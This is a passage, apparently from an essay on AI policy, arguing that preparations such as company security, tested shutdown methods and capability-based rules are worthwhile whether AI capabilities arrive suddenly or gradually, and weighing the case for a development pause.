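A sudden leap from an unknown method would give even less warning, because the usual benchmarks would show nothing unusual until it happened. Only preparations already in place would help, such as good security at AI companies, tested ways of shutting a system down, and rules that cover any sufficiently capable AI, whatever method it uses. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute would not cover a system of the kind Byrnes describes, which could run on a single gaming chip. Such preparations are also useful if AI arrives gradually, so governments can adopt them without settling the dispute over jumps. Measures with major drawbacks, such as a long pause in development, are harder to justify on the chance of a leap alone, since the Lindy calculation that allows for a breakthrough within three years also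 allows for a wait of more than eighty.
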